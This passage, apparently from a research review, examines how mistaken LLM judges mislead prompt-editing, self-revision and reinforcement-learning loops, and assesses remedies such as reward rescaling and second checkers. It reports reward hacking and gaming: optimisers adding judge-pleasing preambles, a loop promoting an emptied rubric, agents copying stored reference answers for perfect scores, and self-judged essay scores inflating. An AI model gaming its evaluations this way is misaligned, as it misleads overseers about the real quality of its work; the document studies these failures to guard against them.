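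Wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons. They also caused none in 12 more, in which a language-model critic judged the answers and the labels were used only to improve the critic's own prompt. The only significant harm came from wrong answers in the validation set, and it appeared in one of 12 exploratory comparisons, on Multistep Arithmetic (p = 0.0238, against a threshold of 0.025). One such result in 12 could easily be chance, though it would make sense for wrong answers to do more damage in the validation set, since it is used to choose which prompt to keep.

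Leaving the answers out altogether did hurt performance on Web of Lies when the researchers kept every edit. Oddly, this was worse than giving wrong answers, probably because the model replied "unknown" too often, and even a random answer usually showed that "unknown" didn't match.

Melcer and colleagues think the prompts mostly gained instructions about the task's format and a general method, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to finish, and rarely a lesson from a particular question. TextGrad's improved maths prompt fits this explanation, since the additions are instructions to restate the problem, break it into steps and check the calculations. A judge's criticism of almost any answer, right or wrong, could lead to that advice. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without any examples also raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Feedback from examples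 worked better, though, on Multistep Arithmetic and, without validation, on Web of Lies.

Longer training gave similar results. Over ten passes through the same 30 questions, accuracy on those questions hardly improved after the first pass. Prompts trained on wrong labels didn't learn to reproduce them, even on GPQA, where one sentence telling the model to pick the option after the correct one would have matched nearly all the wrong labels. Numerical training would probably have found that pattern. The editor may also have ignored labels it could tell were wrong. A weaker editor, or one working on questions it can't answer, might not ignore them.

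The null results are limited by the tests' power, which is the chance that a test detects a real effect. For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), the power was 0.79 in the unvalidated comparisons, which had 30 runs per setting, and only 0.12 in the validated ones, which had five. The validated runs would therefore have missed even a large loss about seven times in eight, so they provide almost no evidence about whether wrong labels do harm. The unvalidated runs are decent evidence against a large loss, but they could have missed a moderate one. All of these results come from one model. The experiments cost about $42,500 in model use, which helps explain why nobody ran more.

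### A false rule that raised the score

One prompt from these experiments did especially well on Web of Lies, so Melcer and colleagues traced its origin. In one puzzle, it was impossible to tell whether one of the three people was lying. The model had answered "unknown" for all three, and the critic wrongly claimed that all three were telling the truth. The feedback then became a general rule that the puzzles always have definite answers and that "unknown" is a sign that more analysis is needed.

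The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because "unknown" was rarely correct and the model answered it too readily. When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, the section containing this rule mattered. Feedback based on the correct answers usually led to a milder and truer instruction to try several approaches before concluding "unknown", but the model often failed to follow it.

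This false rule would pass validation as long as few of the validation questions had uncertain answers. In medicine, a model prompted to assume that every question has a definite answer might do well on an exam and then mislead patients about treatments whose benefits trials haven't settled.

In the same case, at least, validation helped mostly by giving the editor more chances to find a good prompt. A follow-up compared 40 unvalidated runs, which kept every edit, with 15 validated runs for each number of candidates. Generating five candidates per step and keeping the best was clearly better than keeping every edit (p = 0.0014), but generating only one and rejecting it if it was worse made no significant difference (p = 0.44).

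### Criticism of answers that were already right

The judge in the aortic example had to criticise an answer it considered accurate. In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of feedback is a major source of bad edits. They started from a prompt with 74.1% accuracy. An edit based on a wrong answer raised accuracy to 88.9%, and an edit based on a right answer lowered it to 38.5%.

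The average effect is much smaller. The table shows accuracy on three of their tasks, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4o giving the feedback.

| Source of feedback | School maths | Yes/no questions | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right answers only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| Right and wrong answers | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Wrong answers only, no regression check | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
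| Wrong answers only, with regression check | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

Feedback on right answers mostly had no effect. The two drops are under two points on tests of 100 questions, which is small compared with the four-point change in the object-counting score from changing one minor setting of the method. Asking a judge to criticize right answers is still a poor use of it. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model asked to improve a correct answer produces random or stylistic criticism. This is plausible, since their instructions tell it to be "very creative, critical, and intelligent", which may lead it to invent faults.

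They present learning only from errors as new, although ProTeGi already did it. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) describes a variant of ProTeGi that instead draws "positive gradients" from correct examples. Correct examples might well be useful for showing an editor what to preserve, which is a different task from finding fault with them.

Learning only from errors has its own problem, because each hard question can add another instruction to the prompt. In one run without a regression check, accuracy rose to 88.9% and then fell to 73.2% by step 12, when the prompt had passed 1,000 tokens. Another prompt, for general yes/no questions, ended up with instructions to define what counts as a "project", including TV shows, specials and spinoffs. Those instructions must have come from one or two particular questions, so prompts do sometimes pick up lessons specific to individual questions, though they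 seldom did in the experiments with wrong labels.

STEVE's check weighs the errors that an edit fixes against the successes it breaks:

score = improvement on 4 failed questions − λ × loss on 20 questions the original prompt got right

where λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per step, and the loss can't be negative. Suppose an early edit fixes one of the four failures, an improvement of 0.25. If it breaks two of the other 20, its score is 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, so it is eligible to replace the current prompt. If it breaks four, its score is −0.05 and the method rejects it. With newer models (GPT-5.4 mini answering and GPT-5.4 editing), STEVE beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two puzzle tasks, but by no more than half a point on maths and coding tests with at least 800 questions each.

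### Several criteria at once

A medical answer has to be correct, mention risks and stay readable, and feedback on these criteria can conflict. In numerical training, if two gradients point in partly opposite directions, the algorithm can calculate how much they conflict and remove the conflicting part of one. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) points out that nobody can do this calculation with written feedback such as "make the coherence rubric more specific" and "simplify the fluency criteria".

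One study used written feedback to try to improve the prompt of a judge that scored news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. The original prompt contained only an instruction to rate each from 1 to 5. The study tested five ways of dividing the work among model calls, each with and without validation, and measured the correlation between the judge's scores and those of experts. In six of the ten setups, no edited prompt beat the original. The clearest gain, from 0.274 to 0.305, came from optimising each criterion in a separate run with validation. Without validation, the correlation in one setup fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step. Validation stopped such declines but rarely produced an improvement.

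One suggested cause is that feedback becomes vague when a model has to comment on all four criteria together. Another model rated how closely each piece of feedback focused on a given criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 out of 10 for separate feedback to 3.7 for combined feedback. Part of this drop may come from the scoring method, because the rater had to give a low score to feedback that mostly addressed other criteria, as feedback on all four will even if it is specific. The editor followed separate and combined feedback about equally closely (7.8 to 8.8 out of 10), so it evidently didn't filter out poor advice.

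Instructions that help separately can also do harm when combined, which fits poorly with the gradient comparison. Darshan and Divekar took the most successful instruction for each of four criteria from separate runs and put them all into one prompt. The best correlation was 0.232, compared with 0.285 for the original prompt. They attribute the drop to unequal length, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 words while the relevance instruction had about four. They didn't test that explanation, and each setup had only three runs.

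### Why a rough hint can still help

Written feedback can be useful without being a gradient. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) states that such feedback isn't a literal gradient and treats it as a rough hint about what to try. The method keeps one best version of a text. A model reads all the comments so far and proposes a new version, which replaces the current best only if it wins a comparison between the two. A bad comment can waste an attempt, but a worse version replaces the best one only if the comparison is also wrong.

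Their mathematical argument makes the assumption explicit. Suppose a hint points on average in the direction of the true gradient, with strength α, and has random error of relative size σ. Under idealised conditions, each step shrinks the expected distance from the best possible score by at least the factor

1 − (μ ÷ L) × α² ÷ (α² + σ²)

where μ and L describe the shape of the problem. If α is 1, raising σ from 0 to 3 makes progress about ten times slower but doesn't stop it. This resembles the result for a judge with random errors and a positive J. It also depends on the same condition, that the feedback is right on average, and the proof applies to smooth numerical spaces, so Lee and colleagues offer it as motivation rather than a guarantee for text.

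They tested the method on designing drug-like molecules for six proteins, with chemistry software scoring each candidate. The average score was 9.91 with the real comments, 8.17 when the model learned only whether each new molecule was better, and 8.13 with no feedback. Shuffling the comments so they described the wrong molecules gave 7.81, slightly worse than no feedback, even though the software still decided what to keep. The content of the comments clearly mattered much more than in the experiments with wrong labels, probably because general advice about careful reasoning won't produce a molecule that fits a particular protein.

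Shuffling only some of the comments did less damage. With half of them shuffled, the score fell from 10.62 to 10.21 on one protein, from 9.62 to 8.92 on another and from 10.19 to 8.75 on a third. These figures are rough, because scores on the first two proteins did not fall consistently between a quarter and a half shuffled. Shuffling also mimics only random error, and a critic that always recommended the same harmful change would be a harder test.

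The method also did about as well as GEPA, a leading prompt optimiser, on four language tasks. For these tasks, a model proposed patterns in the cases where one prompt did better than another, and a program kept only the patterns that passed a statistical test and appeared in at least three examples. This is probably the closest written feedback comes to averaging, since a criticism of one answer can't become an instruction until other answers support it.

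### When a wrong comment does harm

Suppose a judge wrongly fails the chatbot's answer that antibiotics make little difference to acute rhinosinusitis. If the judge writes that the chatbot should weigh the evidence more carefully, the editor will add an instruction to do so, which is harmless and may even help. But if the judge writes that the chatbot should have recommended antibiotics, the editor may add a rule to recommend them for sinus infections, and later patients will get bad advice.

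Validation won't reliably catch that rule. If 2% of questions concern sinus infections, a random set of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. If it contains one, the edit can still pass by correcting the answers to two other questions. A larger set helps, as does adding questions the new rule would affect. But if the judge that wrote the criticism also marks the validation answers, it will probably count the bad advice as an improvement, however many questions there are.

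## How prompt-editing and self-revision loops follow a wrong verdict

A prompt editor can follow a wrong verdict even when the judge's comment contains no bad advice. The comment may ask only for a different word, and the loop will record an improvement even though nothing improved.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about medicines and gets 70 right. The reference answers all use the term "adverse effects". The judge fails 20 of the right answers because they use "side effects" instead, and it passes five of the wrong ones. It comments that those 20 right answers don't address adverse effects. The model that edits the prompt reads these comments and adds a rule to always use the exact term "adverse effects". The chatbot then answers the questions again, with the same content and the new term.

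| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 50 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 5 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Pass rate | 55% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

More wrong answers pass in this example because the expected term makes them look complete. A check that keeps any edit that raises the pass rate will keep this one. The judge's false-negative rate has fallen to zero, although it would still reject the synonym, and its J has dropped from 0.55 to 0.50. Wrong labels did little harm in Melcer and colleagues' experiments, but most edits there gave general advice, while this one is fitted to a specific mistake by one judge.

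### Ten test suites in commercial use

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes something very similar. This field report covers several months of running prompt-editing loops on contracts, compliance checks and code, using ten test suites. In two suites, with 100 and 47 cases, an agent wrote free-form comments on contracts and a judge checked them against written requirements. In seven compliance suites, with only 9 to 19 cases each, the agent had to decide whether a clause broke a policy, pick out the offending passage and explain the problem. A judge then compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. In the tenth suite, a judge scored 54 directories of code from 1 to 5.

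In one compliance case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement. The agent explained that the contractor couldn't control the target, while the reviewer wrote that it belonged in a different type of contract. Both reasons are sensible, but the judge failed the agent's explanation because it lacked a stock phrase. Another judge failed an agent because it flagged a forbidden three-year term with automatic renewal rather than a stray semicolon in the same clause.

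The optimiser, the model that edits the prompt, made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms favoured by the judge of explanations. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi reports that the agent had become no better at finding faulty clauses, but gives no figures for this. The two rates may also cover different sets of answers, since in suites this small 23.1% is most likely 3 out of 13, and no whole number out of 13 makes 80.0%. Still, it's hard to see how an edit that changed only the wording could have improved the legal analysis that much.

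The code judge was too lenient. One program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which eventually causes a crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to an interface component that never closed its event subscriptions, and the expert gave it 2. A third program had production passwords in its code and silently discarded every error, but the judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. The judge had evidently detected the error handling and misjudged it, so prompting it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

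A judge that correctly applies its reference labels can also mislead the loop if those labels are wrong. In one case, a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels. It marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labelled compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, although the agent needed them for other contracts.

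In an early version of the loop meant to improve the code judge's prompt, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose with no scores in it, and the program that collected the scores silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the loop chose the emptied prompt as the best one.

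Giving every program a score of 3 can produce a smaller average error than using a real judge. If three programs deserve 2, 3 and 4, the constant score is off by an average of 0.67 points. A judge that gives them 3, 4 and 5 ranks them correctly but is off by 1 point on each.

Some agents in early runs also got perfect scores by finding and copying stored answers from previous evaluations. A better judge would not have prevented this, because the copied answers matched the reference.

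### Six attempts to improve the judge

The obvious remedy for a lenient judge is a better rubric. Wahi tested six versions of the code judge's prompt on the same 54 directories. Exact agreement is the share of directories where the judge's score matched the reference score. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error in points |
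|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% (25) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for subscriptions left open | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, with the same rubric | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

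Four rounds of rewriting achieved nothing, but having the judge give its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi explains that a judge that writes its score first then makes up reasons to justify it. This fits the earlier experiment on school maths, in which a judge that had to give its score first accepted most wrong answers.

The percentages rest on small differences between single runs. The last round scored five directories higher than the round before it and only three higher than the original rubric. Repeating an unchanged suite usually changed the result by no more than one case, so the five-directory gain is probably real, but the three-directory gain is less convincing. All the agents and judges came from one model family, and a judge from another family might respond differently.

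Senior engineers provided the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 directories. A model scored the other 39, after the developers had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, so most of the table shows how well one model agrees with another.

The judge agreed with the reference on 80% of the 15 directories used to tune its prompt but on only 51.9% of all 54, which Wahi attributes to overfitting. If those are the 15 that the engineers scored, the judge agreed with the reference on 12 of them and on 16 of the other 39, and some of that gap may come from the model's labels rather than the prompt.

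Telling a judge to be stricter can also make it report flaws that aren't there. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gave models stored notes that urged rigour, then asked them to assess arguments. Without the notes, the models wrongly reported flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With the notes, the rate rose to 64.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53.9% for Claude Fable 5. A loop that adds a warning to the judge's prompt after every lenient mark could easily have the same effect.

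### An acceptance rule that limits the judge

Wahi concludes that a judge should advise the loop without having the final say. In the resulting system, one model diagnoses the agent's failures, a second drafts an edit and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the text of the edit. None of them can change the prompt. A coordinating agent applies an edit *p* to the prompt *S* only if

M(*p*) = 1 and T(*p*) = 1

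and keeps it only if

R(*S* with *p*) ≥ R(*S*)

M is 1 if the edit passes a set of mechanical checks, T is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The mechanical checks limit how many instructions and examples an edit can add, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the agent's output will keep its format. An edit that fails any of these checks is rejected even if the Teacher approves it. The loop also reverses any edit that lowers the pass rate, even one the Teacher approved.

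Across about 50 rounds, the system logged 13 rejections and reversals. Six were edits that the Teacher approved but that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence for rerunning the tests, since even a careful reader can't tell from an edit's text how a model will respond to it.

The total of 13 makes the system look slightly better than it was. It includes the emptied prompt, which the early loop had promoted and only a human audit had caught. It also includes two edits that exceeded the mechanical check's limit on examples, which was lower than the limit in the optimiser's instructions.

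The larger weakness is in R. Wahi calls re-evaluation the ground truth for keeping an edit, but the pass rate depends on the judge and the labels. The edit that deleted the tax rules would satisfy R because it improved agreement with the wrong label, and the stock preamble would satisfy it by raising the pass rate for explanations. The Teacher might have flagged both edits, but the rule gives it no way to detect a wrong label. Re-evaluation overrides the model that reviews the edits, but it still relies on the judge that marks the answers.

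In the 100-case suite, the optimiser saw 81 cases but not the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points (nine cases) on the first group and 10.5 points (two cases) on the second. The gain on unseen cases suggests that the prompt hasn't merely memorised the training cases. But wording that gets the judge to pass bad outputs on the 81 cases will do the same on the other 19, so only a check that doesn't rely on the same judge can expose the problem.

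*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a self-revision loop can make an agent steadily worse even though every edit passes the loop's test. The proof uses a measured score, which counts the tasks the agent solves within a time limit, and a true score, which counts every task it would eventually solve. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count. If each edit makes one task fast enough to count and makes another unsolvable, five edits raise the measured score from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. A judge that overlooks some kinds of error differs from a time limit but can allow a similar decline, because the loop can't detect a loss that its test doesn't measure.

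Re-evaluation is less independent still if the judge can see earlier verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can use tools to gather evidence. A single plainly worded cue in the prompt, such as a previous verdict, overturned many of their correct verdicts. The proprietary judges often found the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, then changed the verdict to match the cue. When a judge would otherwise have been wrong, the cue corrected it 30% of the time, so earlier verdicts have some value. But a judge that has rejected "side effects" shouldn't see that rejection when it marks the next version.

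One advantage of prompt editing over training is that people can read what the loop has learned. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimised prompts against deliberately faulty rewards. The measured reward rose while the true reward generally fell, and the prompts often described in plain language how to exploit the faulty reward. Deleting those instructions raised the true reward again.

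That works best when the reader knows which trick to look for, as the model that cleaned up these prompts did. A rule about saying "adverse effects" would look reasonable to someone who didn't know the judge's weakness. Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that even a visible edit can have effects that are hard to foresee.

### Models that revise their own answers

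Self-revision is a shorter loop, often with no test between the criticism and the answer the user receives. In early work described in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made the answers worse. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing success at self-correction with prompted feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to it. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studied loops that keep a revision only if the model itself rates it higher, and found that they amplify the model's bias towards its own output.

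Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed that the scores in such a loop can become inflated. They had GPT-3.5 both judge and rewrite 23 college application essays five times, and paid people to score the essays with the same rubric. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round.

When another copy of GPT-3.5 marked each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. Scores were clearly inflated only when the judge and the writer saw the same number of earlier rounds. This suggests that the inflation came more from the shared conversation than from a general weakness in marking essays. The problem was milder with GPT-4.

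*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, late 2025) found that newer models still struggled to improve an answer unaided. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, maths, the humanities and other subjects. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist. By the fifth turn, GPT-5's pass rate had risen by 1.7 percentage points from 27.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.8 points from 29.5%.

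The models could usually fix a fault once told about it. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4% when the researchers told it which items it had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it saw the whole checklist but not which items it had missed. When the feedback covered only half of the items, models fixed those and made much less progress on the rest. Self-revision therefore depends heavily on what the criticism mentions, which is a problem if the criticism is wrong.

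Self-revision works much better when the model can check its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task. One was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on SAT from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

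On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 35% to 34.5%, but it had replaced more than a third of its right answers with wrong ones. In the word game Codenames, it changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Most medical advice can't be checked as simply as SAT answers can, so revision is probably riskier there.

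A model that is usually right also has more to lose. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the answers that revision repairs from those that it spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89% of the questions correctly. Revision had a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 5.4%, but because far more answers were right than wrong to begin with, it corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159. At that starting accuracy, revision improves the total only if the recovery rate is more than eight times the harm rate.

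Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of the 28 BoolQ settings that Zhang examined, compared with 10 of 28 on school maths. In a separate test on BoolQ, instructions that pressed a model harder to change its answer ruined more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. The counts across settings show that revision often lowers accuracy on questions like BoolQ's, but they don't rank the models reliably because the settings used different prompts and answer formats.

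A model may also be less likely to reject a claim because the claim is its own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) presented models with an identically worded wrong claim, either as part of their own thoughts or as coming from someone else. The models explicitly rejected the claim more often when it came from someone else. A fresh copy of the model may therefore review an answer better if the answer is presented as another writer's work. Using a fresh copy would also avoid the shared conversation that inflated the essay scores.

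The opposite danger with outside criticism is that the model may accept it even when it is wrong. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five coding models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 538 faulty Python programs, each with a plausible but wrong diagnosis of its fault. The models overwhelmingly recognised that the diagnosis was wrong when asked only to judge it, but tended to follow it when asked for a repair. The three open-weight models did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

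For programs that a wrong diagnosis had already made worse, the models received a new wrong diagnosis in each of up to five rounds, along with the results of a failing test. Most of the programs stayed broken. The models then had five rounds to repair them using their own diagnoses, but usually failed to make them any better than the original faulty versions. The models did little or no reasoning in the main experiments. Allowing more reasoning in a smaller test didn't help, partly because several models used up their word limit before writing any code.

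Some of the newest models resist false criticism better, but none is immune. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed 14 recent models for faults in correct work. The share of runs in which a model then damaged that work ranged from an eighth, for Claude Sonnet 5, to about three-fifths, for the worst model. Telling two of the models not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check cut their share of damaging runs by about two-thirds.

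The same rule could protect the chatbot's answer about antibiotics. The chatbot would keep its statement that the drugs make little difference unless the critic quoted a passage from the review that contradicted it. The chatbot would still have to check that the passage supported the criticism.

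## Correcting for errors that are known

A developer who has measured a judge's errors can often reduce their effect without finding a better judge. The right remedy depends on whether the developer knows both error rates, only which kind of error is more common, or only that the judge has a particular bias. Generating more answers per question is a poor substitute for these remedies. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on school maths problems with artificial judging errors and recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Most of the remedies apply to training rather than prompt editing, because a prompt editor has no reward to rescale and relies more on mechanical acceptance checks.

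### Rescaling the reward

If the developer knows both FPR and FNR, each reward can become

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) ÷ J

A judge with an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30 has a J of 0.60. The correction makes a pass worth (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60 = 1.5 and a fail worth (0 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60 = −0.17. Right answers pass 70% of the time, so they earn 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average. Wrong answers pass 10% of the time, so they average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. A perfect judge would give the same averages. The correction doesn't remove individual mistakes, so a right answer that the judge fails still gets −0.17.

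El Mansouri and colleagues adapted the formula from research on mislabelled training data. They point out that it has no effect in ordinary GRPO. Subtracting the group's average removes any shift in the rewards, and dividing by their standard deviation removes any change of scale. If the judge passes three answers out of eight, for example, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.5 and −0.17. The correction therefore has to come after this normalisation or replace part of it. El Mansouri and colleagues still subtract the average, but they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. On a question that the policy gets right half the time, this makes each advantage about 1.6 times as large, which offsets the weakening caused by this judge's errors.

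In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, correcting with one pair of error rates for all questions divides every advantage by J. A developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. The correction can therefore help a policy that the penalty was holding back, but it adds no information about which answers are right.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction during training. When they flipped rewards artificially, and so knew the exact error rates, the correction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.9% to 31.6%, which closed only about a quarter of the gap to the 52.2% the model reached with perfect rewards. With real reward models, whose error rates they had to estimate, the correction improved Dr. GRPO's scores by 2.3 to 6.7 points on school maths and by at most 1.5 points on code.

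Some of these gains may be due to chance. The researchers also ran ordinary GRPO with rescaled rewards and the usual divisor. By their algebra, the rescaling should have changed nothing, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. The full correction raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same comparison.

The correction becomes unstable as J shrinks. With an FPR of 0.40 and an FNR of 0.50, J is 0.10, so a pass is worth 6 and a fail −4. Right answers still average 1 and wrong ones 0 over many verdicts, but a few mistaken passes can dominate a small group. Errors in measuring J also matter more. If J is 0.10 but the developer measures it as 0.05, every update is twice as large as it should be.

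El Mansouri and colleagues calculate how many labelled answers are enough to estimate J to within a given percentage. For an error of at most 20%, with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 610 right and 610 wrong answers when J is 0.60, and about 22,000 of each when J is 0.10. This guarantee is cautious, and the usual approximation for a confidence interval requires only about 80 and 4,700 of each, but the number still grows rapidly as J falls. The source of the labelled answers also matters. The researchers made their wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by changing a number, and a judge may catch those more easily than a policy's own plausible mistakes.

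The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on every question. Suppose the judge has its usual rates of 0.10 and 0.30 on half of the questions, but the rest are on unfamiliar topics, where its FPR and FNR are both 0.60. Its J on the unfamiliar questions is −0.20, so it pushes the policy towards wrong answers. The overall rates are 0.35 and 0.45, which give a J of 0.20. Dividing by 0.20 makes the updates on familiar questions three times as strong as they should be, and it makes the push towards wrong answers on unfamiliar questions five times as strong as it was without the correction.

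A correction can fail in this way on real errors. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed, even with the true error rates, when Zhu and Kang took wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes. Only rechecking the reference answers helped. Repairing individual questions can take fairly little work if the errors are concentrated in a few of them. In Zhang's study of short Python tasks, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the cases where a solution passed but would have failed a larger set of tests.

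### Rechecking rejections

A developer may know only that the judge rejects too many right answers. The correction that Cai and colleagues proposed, which failed on Zhu and Kang's data, needs only the false negative rate (FNR), the share of right answers the judge rejects. Cai and colleagues estimated this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, this approach gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

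A simpler approach is to have a second checker review every rejected answer and pass the ones it accepts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, did this for a rule-based maths checker that often failed correct answers because of their wording or notation. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of 226,000 answers the rules had rejected were right, and a manual review of 200 of the answers they accepted found one mistake. The researchers then trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to do the rechecking.

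They tested it inside training, where it added only 6% to the cost. Average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one Qwen policy and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Much of this gain came from a test they had built from questions whose answers are hard to check. On the three standard maths tests, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. Those tests used the original marking rules, so they may have missed some of the improvement. But the researchers chose training questions on which the rules were known to reject right answers, so the gains would probably be smaller with a typical set of questions.

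Rechecking also gives wrong answers a second chance to pass. Suppose both checkers have an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30, and their errors are independent. A right answer now fails only if both reject it, so the FNR drops to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A wrong answer passes if either accepts it, so the FPR rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. J improves from 0.60 to 0.72, but a policy that learns to fool either checker will be rewarded for it. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's FPR is unreported. They also describe a policy that learned to exploit a model-based checker after the developers had fine-tuned the checker for the job.

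### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Sometimes the developer has a much better judge that is too expensive to use on everything. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, used a fast reward model to compare most pairs of answers and sent the pairs where its output was uncertain to a strong language-model judge. On fixed benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending the same number of pairs at random. Using this method in training also improved the policy.

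The benefit depends on how well the cheap judge's confidence predicts its mistakes. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 pairs wrong, and 70 of those are among the 200 it is least confident about. Sending those 200 to a perfect judge would correct 70 mistakes, while sending a random 200 would correct about 20. The 30 mistakes outside the least-confident 200 would remain. Those may be the dangerous ones in training, since a judge may also be confident when a policy reliably fools it.

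Using a trusted checker at regular intervals avoids this dependence on the judge's confidence. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried this with the faulty checkers that had made policies stop improving or collapse. A perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to get the stalled policies learning again, though more slowly. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the word that triggered the error. If a perfect checker is needed that often, it may be better to fix the faulty judge.

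### Requiring two judges to agree

If wrong acceptances are the main problem, requiring two judges to accept each answer reduces them, but it also rejects more right answers. With the same error rates and independent errors, the probability that a wrong answer passes falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that a right answer passes falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so more than half of the right answers now fail.

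| Rule | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both judges must accept | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Either judge may accept | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

If errors are random, requiring two judges to agree makes this judge worse because it was already too strict. The same requirement would help a lenient judge with the two error rates swapped, raising J from 0.60 to 0.72. It may still be worthwhile for the strict judge if the policy can learn to trigger wrong acceptances, since the policy would then have to trigger them from both judges at once.

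In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as right. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors]

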